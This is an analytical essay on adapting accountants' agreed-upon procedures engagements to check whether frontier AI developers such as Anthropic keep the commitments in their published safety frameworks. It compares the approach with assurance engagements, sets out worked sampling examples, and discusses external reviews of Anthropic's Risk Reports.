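# Agreed-upon procedures engagements as a model for reviewing frontier AI safety frameworks

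## How an agreed-upon procedures engagement works and how it differs from assurance

In an agreed-upon procedures (AUP) engagement, a practitioner, usually an accountant, performs checks agreed with a client in advance and reports the factual result of each one. The practitioner gives no opinion on what the results mean as a whole, so readers have to judge that for themselves. Accountants have done this work for decades, on matters such as grant spending, airline passenger numbers and the destruction of counterfeit goods. The main international rules are in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400.

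An AUP engagement might also help outsiders check on AI companies. The developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from those models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. A framework typically commits the developer to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model has them. Anyone can read these commitments, but most of the evidence about whether the developer keeps them is in internal test logs, access records and the minutes of meetings where someone approved a release. The developer can publish a summary, but readers can't check it against the originals, which the developer has some good reasons (security, trade secrets) to keep private. An outside reviewer therefore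 has to examine the records. The reviewer could ask whether the developer does what its framework says (a compliance review) or whether the framework keeps risk acceptably low (an adequacy review). An AUP engagement is much better suited to a compliance review.

### From purpose to report

An AUP engagement has four parties. The practitioner does the work and signs the report. The engaging party hires the practitioner, the responsible party answers for whatever the practitioner is checking, and the intended users read the report and draw conclusions from it. One organisation can hold several roles. A regulator might hire a practitioner to check a company, or the company might hire the practitioner itself and send the regulator the report. The procedures could be identical in both cases, but a different party would have the main say in choosing them.

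The practitioner starts by finding out what the engagement is for. Under ISRS 4400, the practitioner can then accept the job only if all of these hold:

- The engaging party acknowledges that the procedures are appropriate for the purpose.
- The practitioner expects to be able to get the necessary information.
- It is possible to describe the procedures and findings objectively, in clear terms that don't mislead and that different readers won't interpret differently.
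- The practitioner has no reason to expect a breach of the relevant ethical rules.
- The practitioner has no reason to expect a breach of independence rules, if any apply.

The practitioner must also refuse the engagement if they know of facts indicating that the procedures don't suit its purpose. The IAASB gives three examples: someone has selected the procedures to bias the readers' decisions, the subject matter is unreliable, or an assurance engagement or advisory work would serve the client or readers better. The first example would seem to cover a developer that tried to reassure a regulator by asking for checks on only those commitments it knew it had kept. But the duty to refuse depends on what the practitioner knows, and a practitioner new to AI might not notice what was missing from the list of procedures. As an optional precaution, the practitioner can compare the procedures with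 the text of a law or contract, or ask the engaging party to show them to the intended users beforehand.

The engagement letter comes next and records the purpose, the intended users, the engaging party's acknowledgement and the procedures, including their timing and extent. It also includes any numerical threshold the parties want for what counts as an exception (a result that departs from what the procedure was checking for). The parties can change the procedures partway through as new information emerges, but they then have to agree on amended terms.

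The practitioner performs the procedures as agreed, with little room for professional judgment. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2020), a staff paper on the revision, people who commented on the draft thought practitioners exercised little or no judgment while performing procedures, and the board accepted that the scope for it may be limited. The board also added no requirement for professional skepticism, the questioning attitude that its standards require in audits and other assurance work. Judgment matters more when something unexpected turns up, such as signs of fraud, information that looks misleading or a procedure that the practitioner can't perform as agreed. The law or ethical rules may require the practitioner to report suspected lawbreaking to an outside authority.

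The final report lists each procedure with its finding and details of any exceptions. A finding is a factual result that another practitioner performing the same procedure would be expected to reproduce. Opinions and recommendations are not findings, and a practitioner who also gives recommendations must keep them clearly separate from the AUP report.

The practitioner must state in the report that the engagement is not an assurance engagement, and so the report gives no opinion or assurance conclusion. The practitioner also states that they make no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that additional procedures might have brought other reportable matters to light. A report with no exceptions is therefore evidence of little beyond the items on the list, and a reader who wants to know whether the list was adequate has to judge it directly. For the same reason,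 a practitioner who adds a summary of findings must warn that it doesn't replace the full report.

The practitioner can also restrict who receives or uses the report, where local law allows, for example because it contains confidential information or because there is an increased risk that outsiders will misread the findings. Both reasons could easily apply to a report on a frontier AI developer, but restricting the report would conflict with any aim of informing the public.

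### Which words a practitioner can use

The requirement for clear, objective descriptions rules out much ordinary review language. The IAASB lists "inspect", "compare", "recalculate", "confirm", "trace" and "observe" among the verbs that may be acceptable. "Evaluate", "test", "analyze" and "examine" may be too imprecise unless the practitioner specifies the work involved. "Material" and "significant" are risky because people disagree about what they cover. The phrases "we certify" and "we verify" are also risky, since they imply an assurance opinion.

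None of these words is banned outright, because a term's clarity depends on its context. The IAASB gives "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" as an example of a procedure that would probably fail. Some readers would take "review" to mean that the practitioner had obtained limited assurance, and people differ about what is "reasonable". If a law prescribes vague wording, the practitioner can ask the engaging party to change it or, if that's impossible, to have it defined in the report.

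The same rule would exclude many of the questions people most want to ask about AI safety. "Evaluate whether the safeguards are adequate" has the same defects as the cost-allocation example. "Compare the date on the final test report with the date of the model's release" would probably be acceptable, though it gives the reader far less information.

### The same contracts under three kinds of report

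ISRS 4400 gives an example involving a company's purchasing. The practitioner gets a list from management of all the contracts signed in one year for a certain product and picks out those worth over $25,000. For each one, the practitioner checks the bidding records to see whether at least three contractors from a pre-qualified list submitted bids, and compares the contract price with the amount the company paid.

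In the version of the example with exceptions, the list has 125 contracts, of which 37 are over $25,000. The practitioner finds that 36 of the 37 had at least three qualified bidders. The remaining contract, worth $65,000, had no bidding, which management attributes to an emergency in meeting a deadline. The amount paid also differs from the contract price in 26 cases, which management attributes to a rise in sales tax.

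The practitioner reports all this, attributes the explanations to management, and stops. None of the three procedures involves checking whether there was an emergency, whether the tax rise accounts for the differences, or whether management's list was complete. If someone had left a contract off the list, the practitioner could follow every procedure correctly and never see it. The parties could have agreed extra procedures to cover these points, but the practitioner has no duty to add them.

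In assurance work, by contrast, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to support a conclusion. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, and it covers two levels. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, which the practitioner expresses as a positive opinion. Limited assurance is a lower level, usually expressed as a statement that nothing came to light to suggest a material problem. The IAASB doesn't work through the purchasing example at these levels, but its model conclusions for legal compliance are easy to adapt:

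| | Agreed-upon procedures | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work | The practitioner and the engaging party, by agreement | The practitioner | The practitioner |
| Evidence | Whatever the listed checks produce | Enough for a meaningful level of confidence, often with more weight on inquiries and analysis of figures | Enough to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, with tests of controls where necessary |
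| If something looks wrong | The practitioner reports the exception; new checks need amended terms | The practitioner investigates until able to decide whether there is a material problem | The practitioner reassesses the risks and changes the planned work |
| What the practitioner might write about bidding | 36 of 37 contracts had at least three qualified bidders; one, for $65,000, had no bidding | Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the company broke its bidding policy in any material respect | In our opinion, the company followed its bidding policy in all material respects |

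Both assurance conclusions in the last row depend on whether one contract without bidding is material, which the AUP practitioner never has to decide. An assurance practitioner who thought it was material could write a qualified conclusion, stating that the company complied "except for" that contract, or an adverse one if the problem seemed pervasive. To decide, the practitioner would have to consider whether management's explanation of the emergency was reasonable and consistent with the other evidence, and how reliable management's list was as a source.

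For reasonable assurance, the practitioner also has to look at controls. A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure that modifies a risk and whose presence someone can check. Here it might be a rule that the finance department won't pay an invoice unless three bids are on file. The practitioner has to understand the relevant controls over how the company prepares its information, assess their design and establish that the company has put them in place. Asking staff isn't enough for this. If the practitioner intends to rely on the controls, or can't get enough evidence in other ways, they also have to test whether the controls work in practice. For limited assurance, the practitioner can examine fewer items and do little or no testing of controls.

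Assurance reports have their own weaknesses. "Limited assurance" covers a wide range. The IAASB puts the bottom just above the point where the work gives readers clearly more than inconsequential extra confidence, and the top just below reasonable assurance. Practitioners ordinarily can't quantify the level they reached, so they must summarise the work they did and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. A reader of a clean opinion also might never learn about the $65,000 contract, because the practitioner could judge it immaterial and leave it out, whereas a reader of the AUP report does learn about it. An AUP report can therefore give more detail on individual checks while supporting much weaker conclusions about the company as a whole. For AI, both the proposed AI Assurance Levels and the Illinois audit law call for an auditor's conclusion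 rather than findings alone.

### The US rules

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has its own standard for AUP work, AT-C section 215. The AICPA rewrote it in December 2019 through SSAE No. 19, which applies to reports dated on or after July 15, 2021. The rewrite made large changes that matter for anyone who wants to publish findings about an AI developer.

Under the old rules, the accountant had to ask the responsible party for a written assertion that the subject matter met suitable criteria. Each intended user named in the report had to accept responsibility for the sufficiency of the procedures, a condition that also appears in *AT Section 201* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. The accountant also had to restrict the report to those users. An AUP report for the general public was therefore nearly impossible,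 because there is no practical way to get the public to agree to a list of procedures.

The current rules drop all of this. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020), the practitioner no longer has to request an assertion, can issue a report for general use, and can help develop the procedures during the engagement. Only the engaging party has to acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate, and it can do so any time before the practitioner issues the report. The article gives the example of a landlord who hires a practitioner to check the maintenance costs that tenants share. The tenants no longer have to agree to the procedures before they can use the report. EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) suggests that a large company could use the new form to report progress on its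 hiring goals to all its employees.

An AI developer could do something similar with its safety framework and put the report on its website. The drawback is that nobody outside the company would need to have agreed that the checks were worth doing. Instead, the accountant must include a warning that the procedures may not cover everything a reader cares about and that readers are responsible for deciding whether the procedures suit their purposes. Most members of the public aren't well placed to decide this for AI safety tests. The parties can still ask users to agree to the procedures and restrict the report, as EY notes, so a regulator with enough leverage could insist on the older arrangement.

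US and international practitioners also use slightly different disclaimers. A practitioner following ISRS 4400 must disclaim any view on whether the procedures were appropriate. A US accountant may disclaim any view on whether they were sufficient, but no longer has to.

The US has separate standards for assurance work. AT-C 205 covers examinations, in which the practitioner obtains reasonable assurance and gives an opinion. AT-C 206 covers direct examinations, and AT-C 210 covers reviews, in which the practitioner obtains limited assurance. AT-C 105 contains rules common to all of these and to AUP engagements, which AT-C 215 covers. The AICPA calls them all "attestation engagements", which can be confusing because an AUP engagement involves no assurance in the US either.

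In early 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions to these standards. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, they would take effect on June 15, 2029, if the board adopts them. They would make little difference to AUP work. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* describes only conforming amendments to AT-C 215, with no new requirements specific to it. The draft on reviews is more relevant to AI. Reviewers mostly rely on inquiries and on analysis of figures, and the board reaffirms that inquiries alone can't support limited assurance. When analysing figures is impracticable because the subject matter isn't numerical, the practitioner has to find other procedures. A review of a safety framework would probably require this, since much of a framework concerns decisions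 and safeguards.

### Independence, experts and quality management

The two sets of rules differ most on independence. The AICPA requires a practitioner doing AUP work to be independent of the responsible party, except where a law or regulation obliges the practitioner to take the job. The IESBA Code, the main international ethics code for accountants, requires objectivity in AUP engagements but does not require independence. National rules or a contract can add independence requirements, and the practitioner can also choose to follow some voluntarily. If none apply, the practitioner must state this in the report.

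Most of those who commented on the international draft supported not making independence a precondition. The IAASB also decided not to require practitioners to state whether they are independent, partly on the grounds that there are no criteria for judging independence in AUP work. That seems a bit circular, because a standard-setter could write the criteria. Under the international rules, a firm with a large consulting contract from an AI developer might be able to perform AUP work on that developer, with only a line in the report noting that no independence requirements applied.

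The US position also has a weakness. Practitioners can now help design the procedures and then carry them out, which looks like checking their own work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's ethics staff concluded this poses no actual threat to independence, because the engaging party must also agree that the procedures are appropriate. That reasoning is fairly convincing when the engaging party is a regulator. It is less so when a developer hires the practitioner to check the developer itself, because the only other party judging the procedures is then the one with the most to gain from easy ones.

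An accounting firm working on a safety framework would probably need outside experts for some of the procedures. ISRS 4400 allows this, and the IAASB gives the example of a chemist who measures toxins in grain samples. The practitioner must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, and keeps sole responsibility for the findings. Amendments from the IAASB (2026) tighten these requirements for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. The practitioner must not use an expert who lacks the necessary competence, or one whose objectivity is threatened in ways the practitioner can't reduce to an acceptable level. In the parallel guidance for assurance work, relevant interests include financial stakes, personal and business relationships, and other services the expert provides. I expect this to be a real constraint in AI safety, where many of the people who understand the tests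 well have worked for a developer or hold shares in one.

The firm also needs a system for managing the quality of its work. The 2020 text of ISRS 4400 refers to ISQC 1, which ISQM 1 has since replaced. A practitioner who isn't an accountant can issue a report under ISRS 4400, but must name the quality requirements it applied, and these must be at least as demanding as the ones for accountants. A specialist AI testing organisation could therefore do the work without an accounting firm if it built and maintained such a system.

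## The 2025 proposal for compliance reviews, rewritten as agreed procedures

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews, but there seemed to be no practical guidance on how to conduct one. The proposed reviews would not assess whether a framework is adequate, so a company with a weak one could pass easily.

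Homewood and colleagues break the design of a review into six questions. For each one they suggest three options of increasing ambition, which a company can mix:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the review? | A Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts from several fields |
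| What information can they use? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| How do they assess compliance? | Directly against the framework's text | Against a light set of controls | Against a detailed set of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That the review took place | The overall result to the public, and a summary report to key stakeholders | A summary report to the public, and detailed results to key stakeholders |
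| What does the company delay if it isn't compliant? | Nothing | Certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| When do reviews happen? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They think either of the first two packages is within reach for a leading company's first review.

Structural information covers how a company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts and board minutes. Procedural information covers how it carries out those intentions, and includes process documents, approval emails and request tickets. Operational information mostly comes from watching and talking to people, for example by interviewing staff or following a piece of work from start to finish. Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes test results and system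 logs. A reviewer who sees more of this information can be more confident in the findings, but the company takes on more security risk and more work.

The reviewer also has to turn the framework into something measurable. The method that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as written, either pass/fail or with degrees such as "partially-compliant". In the second method, the company (or a firm it hires) translates the commitments into controls beforehand, and the reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective. The third method is a maturity framework, in which the reviewer places each process on a five-level scale from "reactive" to "optimized" and compares it with a target level. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels when only one of them corresponds to compliance.

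### Who proposes the form by name

Homewood and colleagues never use the term "agreed-upon procedures" or cite the standards for such work, so the comparison with AUP engagements isn't theirs.

The term seems to be rare in other writing on AI audits too. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) write that AI auditing "lacks agreed-upon practices, procedures, taxonomies, and standards", but by "agreed-upon" they mean accepted across the field. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which speaks for US public company auditors, and the AICPA (2025) both recommended independent assurance on AI to the US government, but neither mentioned AUP work. The chartered accountants' institute ICAEW advises practitioners to agree with the client which procedures they will carry out on an AI system, but that would be sensible in an assurance engagement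 too.

According to its sales page *AI Accuracy*, the accounting firm Sensiba offers "AI Agreed-Upon Procedures" reports under AT-C 215, mainly to AI and software companies that sell to large businesses. The work can include recalculating a model's accuracy on a sample and inspecting documents about its training and validation. The reports are meant to help persuade a customer's procurement team that a product works, and they don't cover safety frameworks. Other firms may have similar offers.

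### From controls to procedures

Homewood and colleagues illustrate the control approach with the mock objective that a model's safety case should remain accurate after deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They list five controls under this objective, and the reviewer marks each one as implemented or not.

This is already close to AUP work, because someone has fixed the items in advance and each has a narrow answer. But a yes/no box still leaves the reviewer with a decision. If a company held three of its four quarterly reviews, has it implemented "quarterly threat-model review"? What if it held all four and kept no notes? In an AUP engagement, the parties would have to settle this in the wording of the procedure. The five controls could become:

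| Mock control | Possible procedure | What the finding leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two designated safety-case monitors | Inspect the staff register on a stated date and report how many people it lists in that role | Whether they have time for the job |
| An incident escalation protocol for the on-call engineer | Inspect the protocol for a deadline, then compare the escalation time of each logged incident with it | Whether staff logged every incident |
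| A user feedback triage system for product managers | Select 25 user reports at random and inspect each for a priority rating and an assigned manager | Whether the ratings were sensible |
| Quarterly threat-model review | Inspect four dated review records, one for each quarter, and report any that are missing | Whether the reviewers considered the right threats |
| A safety-case meeting after each release | Take release dates from public announcements and compare each with the date of the next meeting record | Whether the meeting changed anything |

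The objective can't be rewritten this way. To confirm that the safety case remains accurate, somebody has to judge whether its argument still holds given what the company has learned since deployment, and two competent experts could disagree. A practitioner could compare the test scores in the safety case with the latest test logs and report any differences. That would catch an out-of-date number, but the argument might still hold with the new number or fail for an unrelated reason. Deciding that these five controls are the right ones for the objective also takes judgement, because a company could have all five in place and still have a badly wrong safety case.

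The proposal departs from AUP work in other ways:

- Reviewers can grade commitments by degree. An AUP practitioner would report that three of four records exist and wouldn't call this "partially-compliant", unless the parties had defined that label by a fixed count.
- Reviewers recommend improvements, which an AUP practitioner has to keep separate from the findings.
- The company can announce an overall result. An AUP report doesn't have one.
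- Some of the suggested sources, such as casual conversations with employees, are hard to turn into steps that another practitioner could repeat.

Maturity levels are mostly a poor fit for an AUP engagement, though individual items can work. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds, one top-level requirement is that a reviewer can recalculate the company's Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. Recalculating the score would be an ordinary AUP procedure, but deciding whether the company has "adequate metrics", a requirement two levels lower, would not.

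The minimalist package fits the AUP form worst, even though it looks the simplest, because the reviewer has to grade broad commitments directly from high-level documents, which takes a lot of interpretation. A light set of controls, checked against procedural records and perhaps a few system logs, fits better.

### A hypothetical check of access approvals

Suppose a developer's framework requires a manager's written approval before anyone gets access to an unreleased model. The engaging party and the practitioner agree on three steps. The practitioner exports from the access system a list of everyone who gained access in the past year, selects 25 entries with a random number generator, and compares the time of each written approval with the time access began.

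The practitioner finds that 23 of the 25 people had approval beforehand. One approval came two days late, and one entry had no written approval; the developer says a manager agreed orally. The practitioner reports both exceptions and the developer's explanation, but doesn't comment on whether the company's access control is good.

The exception rate in the sample is 8%, but the sample is so small that the rate in a large population could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26% (the 95% confidence interval). A report with no exceptions would also leave a lot of uncertainty. If 5% of a large population were defective, the chance of finding no defects in 25 random picks would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. With 60 picks it would fall to about 5%. A clean sample of 25 is much better evidence against gross failure, because such a sample would occur only about 0.4% of the time if 20% of approvals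 were defective.

This calculation is left out of the report partly because it depends on assumptions that the practitioner hasn't necessarily checked, such as whether the access system records every route to the model. The overall rate can also hide important patterns, such as most of the missing approvals being for one team in the week before a release. And someone has to decide what rate is tolerable. A 5% rate might be acceptable for a model that poses little risk but alarming for one that could help build a biological weapon. A practitioner who wrote "access controls were effective" would be taking a position on all of this, and would need the wider evidence that assurance standards require. The parties could probably agree on a procedure to calculate the interval with a stated formula, since anyone could repeat the arithmetic, but readers would still have to decide whether the result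 was good enough.

Readers can do so only if the practitioner reports the size of the full list, the size of the sample and the selection method. The practitioner should also keep the entry numbers or the random seed. A second practitioner who drew a fresh sample might find no exceptions, or four, even if neither practitioner made a mistake.

### Advantages of the form

The access check has an advantage for a company worried about leaks because it requires only one log and 25 approval records, with no interviews or access to the model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They also rate system logs as highly confidential, so even this check carries some risk, but the developer could reduce that risk by hiding irrelevant fields or having the practitioner work on its premises.

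AUP work might also cost less than an open-ended review, because reviewers' fees typically rise with the time they spend, and a fixed list of procedures limits that time. Checks on governance are likely to be the cheapest. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of company governance, and judge that governance audits cost the least, interfere least with releases and stay valid the longest. The same probably holds for external reviews. However, writing the procedures also costs money, so most of the savings would come from repeating them, and would shrink if the developer kept rewriting its framework.

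Repeatable procedures also make results easier to compare. If two developers agreed to the same access check, a reader could compare a result of 23 out of 25 with one of 19 out of 25. Two grades of "partially-compliant" from different reviewers are harder to compare.

AUP work can also go ahead without agreed criteria for AI safety. Assurance practitioners need suitable criteria, which the AICPA defines as relevant, objective, measurable and complete. The Center for Audit Quality warned that a lack of AI safety standards could prevent auditors from performing assurance engagements. A 2025 report from the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart described the shortage of criteria as a prominent problem, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. These bodies represent people who would sell the assurance, but here they are describing an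 obstacle to their own business. A safety framework could serve as the criteria for a compliance opinion, but if its commitments are vague, they are unlikely to count as measurable. An AUP practitioner can check the measurable commitments and leave the others. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the parties still have to agree on what counts as an approval or an incident.

Lam and colleagues would probably object that a list of findings isn't enough. They argue that an external audit has to determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people can act on it. One answer is to put the decision rule outside the practitioner's report. Homewood and colleagues already suggest that a company define in advance which actions it will delay if it isn't compliant. For example, a company could commit in its framework not to release a model while any exception in the access check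 remains unresolved. The practitioner would report the exceptions, and the company's rule would determine the consequence. A regulator could write similar rules into licence conditions.

### Who should choose the procedures

A developer that chooses its own checks can choose ones it knows it will pass. The proposal from Homewood and colleagues carries the same risk, because the company or its contractor writes the controls. The best remedy is probably to make a regulator the engaging party, or at least to require its agreement to the list of checks. The IAASB notes that regulators, funding bodies and creditors already use AUP reports. A funder that wants to know how a charity spent a grant is in a similar position to an AI regulator, because both know what the other side promised but can't see the records.

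If no regulator has the authority or the staff, several intended users, such as a government testing body, an insurer and a large customer, could agree to the procedures together. This is a weaker safeguard, because the customer might care much more about data privacy than about biological weapons, and all of them depend on the developer to tell them which records exist. It might work to have the developer draft procedures for every commitment and let the users choose among them and set the sample sizes. They could also borrow the idea of testing a random set of controls, for example by agreeing on 50 procedures and having the practitioner draw 20 by lot just before starting. The developer would then have to be ready for all 50 to be confident of a clean report.

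Vague commitments would also go untested. Homewood and colleagues give examples from the frameworks of the time. Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which it could satisfy by doing nothing. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative". No procedure could produce an exception to such commitments, so a developer could improve its results by writing more of them.

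The parties can counter this by agreeing on a numbered list of the framework's commitments and having the practitioner compare it with the procedures and report every commitment that has none. This comparison is itself a legitimate procedure. A reader who learns that the checks covered 18 of 45 commitments is much less likely to overrate a clean result, and the developer has some reason to make the other 27 more specific. Homewood and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers highlight commitments that need clearer definitions.

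AUP engagements work less well when staff withhold information. Employees may fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or want a release to go ahead because their pay depends on it. In a broader review, the reviewer can hold private interviews, and Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told senior management. An AUP practitioner who only inspects records won't hear these things. Practitioners can reduce the problem by drawing samples from system logs or public announcements rather than from lists that managers prepare. Whistleblower protections also help, but they have to come from the company or the law. Neither measure helps much with decisions that nobody wrote down.

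Finally, readers may mistake the report for overall approval. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, warn of a gap between what AI audits can offer and a public expectation that AI services be completely correct and safe. AUP reports seem especially prone to this because an accountant signs them but gives no opinion. Sensiba's marketing blurs this distinction. It correctly says that the firm's AUP reports contain factual results rather than opinions, but it also promotes them as "independent assurance" and "CPA-verified evidence". Some of the procedures it lists involve "evaluating" and "examining", two of the words that the IAASB warns may be too imprecise. The firm's reports may well be more careful.

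Publishing the procedures alongside the findings and the list of omitted commitments would reduce the risk of misreading. The minimalist option of announcing only that a review took place would be a bad choice for AUP work, because the value of that work lies entirely in the specific procedures and findings. Some findings would have to stay unpublished until the developer had fixed the weaknesses they reveal. The parties could publish the procedures before the work starts, so that outside experts can point out gaps in time to fill them. If the practitioner selects the checks at random from a pool, the parties can publish the full pool and keep the selection secret.

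### Accountants, evaluators or both

Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four as low on AI expertise and high on everything else they consider, including compliance reviews and the handling of sensitive information. They rate AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities, as high on AI expertise and low on compliance reviews, which they had not conducted at the time. The Big Four also have plenty of staff, while the evaluation firms had few, but they might decide that the market is too small or too risky for their reputations.

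The AUP form changes how much these weaknesses matter. Comparing approval times with access times takes very little AI expertise, so an accounting firm could do most of the governance checks alone. The expertise matters more when the parties write the procedures. For instance, an accountant might not realise that a test on an early version of a model may reveal little about the version the company released, so might never suggest comparing the version numbers. Evaluators could help write the procedures and could perform technical ones, such as rerunning a sample of tests.

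Evaluators have a conflict of interest if they also test models for the developer. Homewood and colleagues list paid model evaluations among the services that can compromise a reviewer. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run tests may lack the independence to judge how rigorous those tests are. Fixed procedures leave less room for bias, but an evaluator could still discourage the parties from choosing checks that might embarrass it.

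A joint team would cover most of the gaps. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the developer could hire each firm separately, hire them as a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts to the others. They worry that shared work could blur accountability. Subcontracting looks like the best choice for an AUP engagement, because the practitioner who signs the report keeps sole responsibility for it. An accounting firm could sign the report, while one evaluator helps write and perform the technical procedures and another runs the developer's model tests. Few evaluators are qualified to do either job, so it might be difficult to keep the two jobs separate.

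## What AI developers already let outsiders review

Anthropic has promised to hire outsiders to check whether it follows its own safety framework, but no completed check seems to be public. In most of the outside reviews published so far, experts instead investigate a broad question about risk and give their own judgement.

### The promised procedural review

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to have a third party review, "on approximately an annual basis", whether it had kept the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review would "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The changelog records no change to this promise in version 2.1 or 2.2, so it probably dates from version 2.0, in October 2024.

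Anthropic rewrote most of the policy in February 2026 but left the promise in. It appears almost word for word in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and seems to be the latest version. The main difference is that Anthropic no longer says it expects to revise the list of commitments under review.

By December 2026, Anthropic should have commissioned at least one review, and probably two. Anthropic's online history of the policy, last updated in May 2026, mentions none, and no report from one seems to be available elsewhere. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a review has happened. Anthropic may still have kept its promise, because it committed to commissioning the review but didn't commit to publishing it.

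The nearest public equivalent is a review Anthropic did of itself. In October 2024 it reported four shortfalls from the policy's first year:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
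- The tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish a safety margin mentioned in the policy.

An AUP practitioner could have found the late evaluations by comparing two dates. To find the missing techniques, the practitioner would have needed a list of techniques to look for. The change of tasks counts as an exception only on one reading of an ambiguous text, so the parties would have had to agree on the reading first. A practitioner could have checked whether the test plans mentioned the safety margin, but only an expert could judge whether the tests were good enough to establish it. Anthropic also concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, a judgment an AUP practitioner wouldn't make.

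Anthropic doesn't describe the promised review as an AUP engagement, but the form would suit it well. The parties would have to decide which commitments are the "main" ones and which version of the policy applied on each date. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so a review of the whole year would have to cover six texts, including version 2.2. Before July 8, for example, Anthropic had to share its unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff, but now it only has to share them with at least 200 employees. A practitioner who applied the current text to the whole year could miss an exception from the spring.

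The same approach might work for the compliance reviews that G42 has promised.

### External review of Risk Reports

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy introduced another kind of outside review, much closer to an adequacy review. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it describes its models' capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. In an external review, one or more outside organisations read a private version of the report and publish their comments.

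Anthropic says it will work towards doing this routinely, but version 3.4 requires a full external review only if both of these are true:

- **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** Roughly, this means that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether this has happened.
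- **The public version is "significantly redacted".** This means that someone who read only that version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. The responsible officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes) can make this call.

Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, though that review can be private.

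Anthropic selects the reviewers, but must consult its board and get the Trust's approval. Reviewers should have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities and incentives to be candid. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic can withhold material from them only when necessary to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It can split the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them.

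The reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also assess the redactions. They can't reveal confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Anthropic has already obtained some reviews of this kind. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

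A dispute over the August 2026 report shows what this adds to a check of the facts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An AUP practitioner could have recalculated the 1.97 and reported that it was below two, which would have made the public statement look fine.

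### Facts and judgements in version 3.4

Some of Anthropic's commitments are simple matters of fact. "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" requires only a comparison of dates. By contrast, the external reviewer's duty to assess the "strength of the Risk Report's reasoning and analysis" clearly requires expert judgement. Many other commitments involve some of each:

| Commitment | What a practitioner could check | What needs expert judgement |
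|---|---|---|
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | The dates of the determination and the publication | Whether Anthropic should have made the determination sooner |
| Get the Trust's approval for external reviewers | Whether the approval came before the reviewer received the report | Whether the reviewer has enough expertise |
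| Use reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic | Whether each person involved signed a declaration | Whether other incentives might make them less candid |
| Disclose every redaction in the public Risk Report | Whether a comparison with the private version reveals unmarked cuts | Whether the redactions are reasonable |
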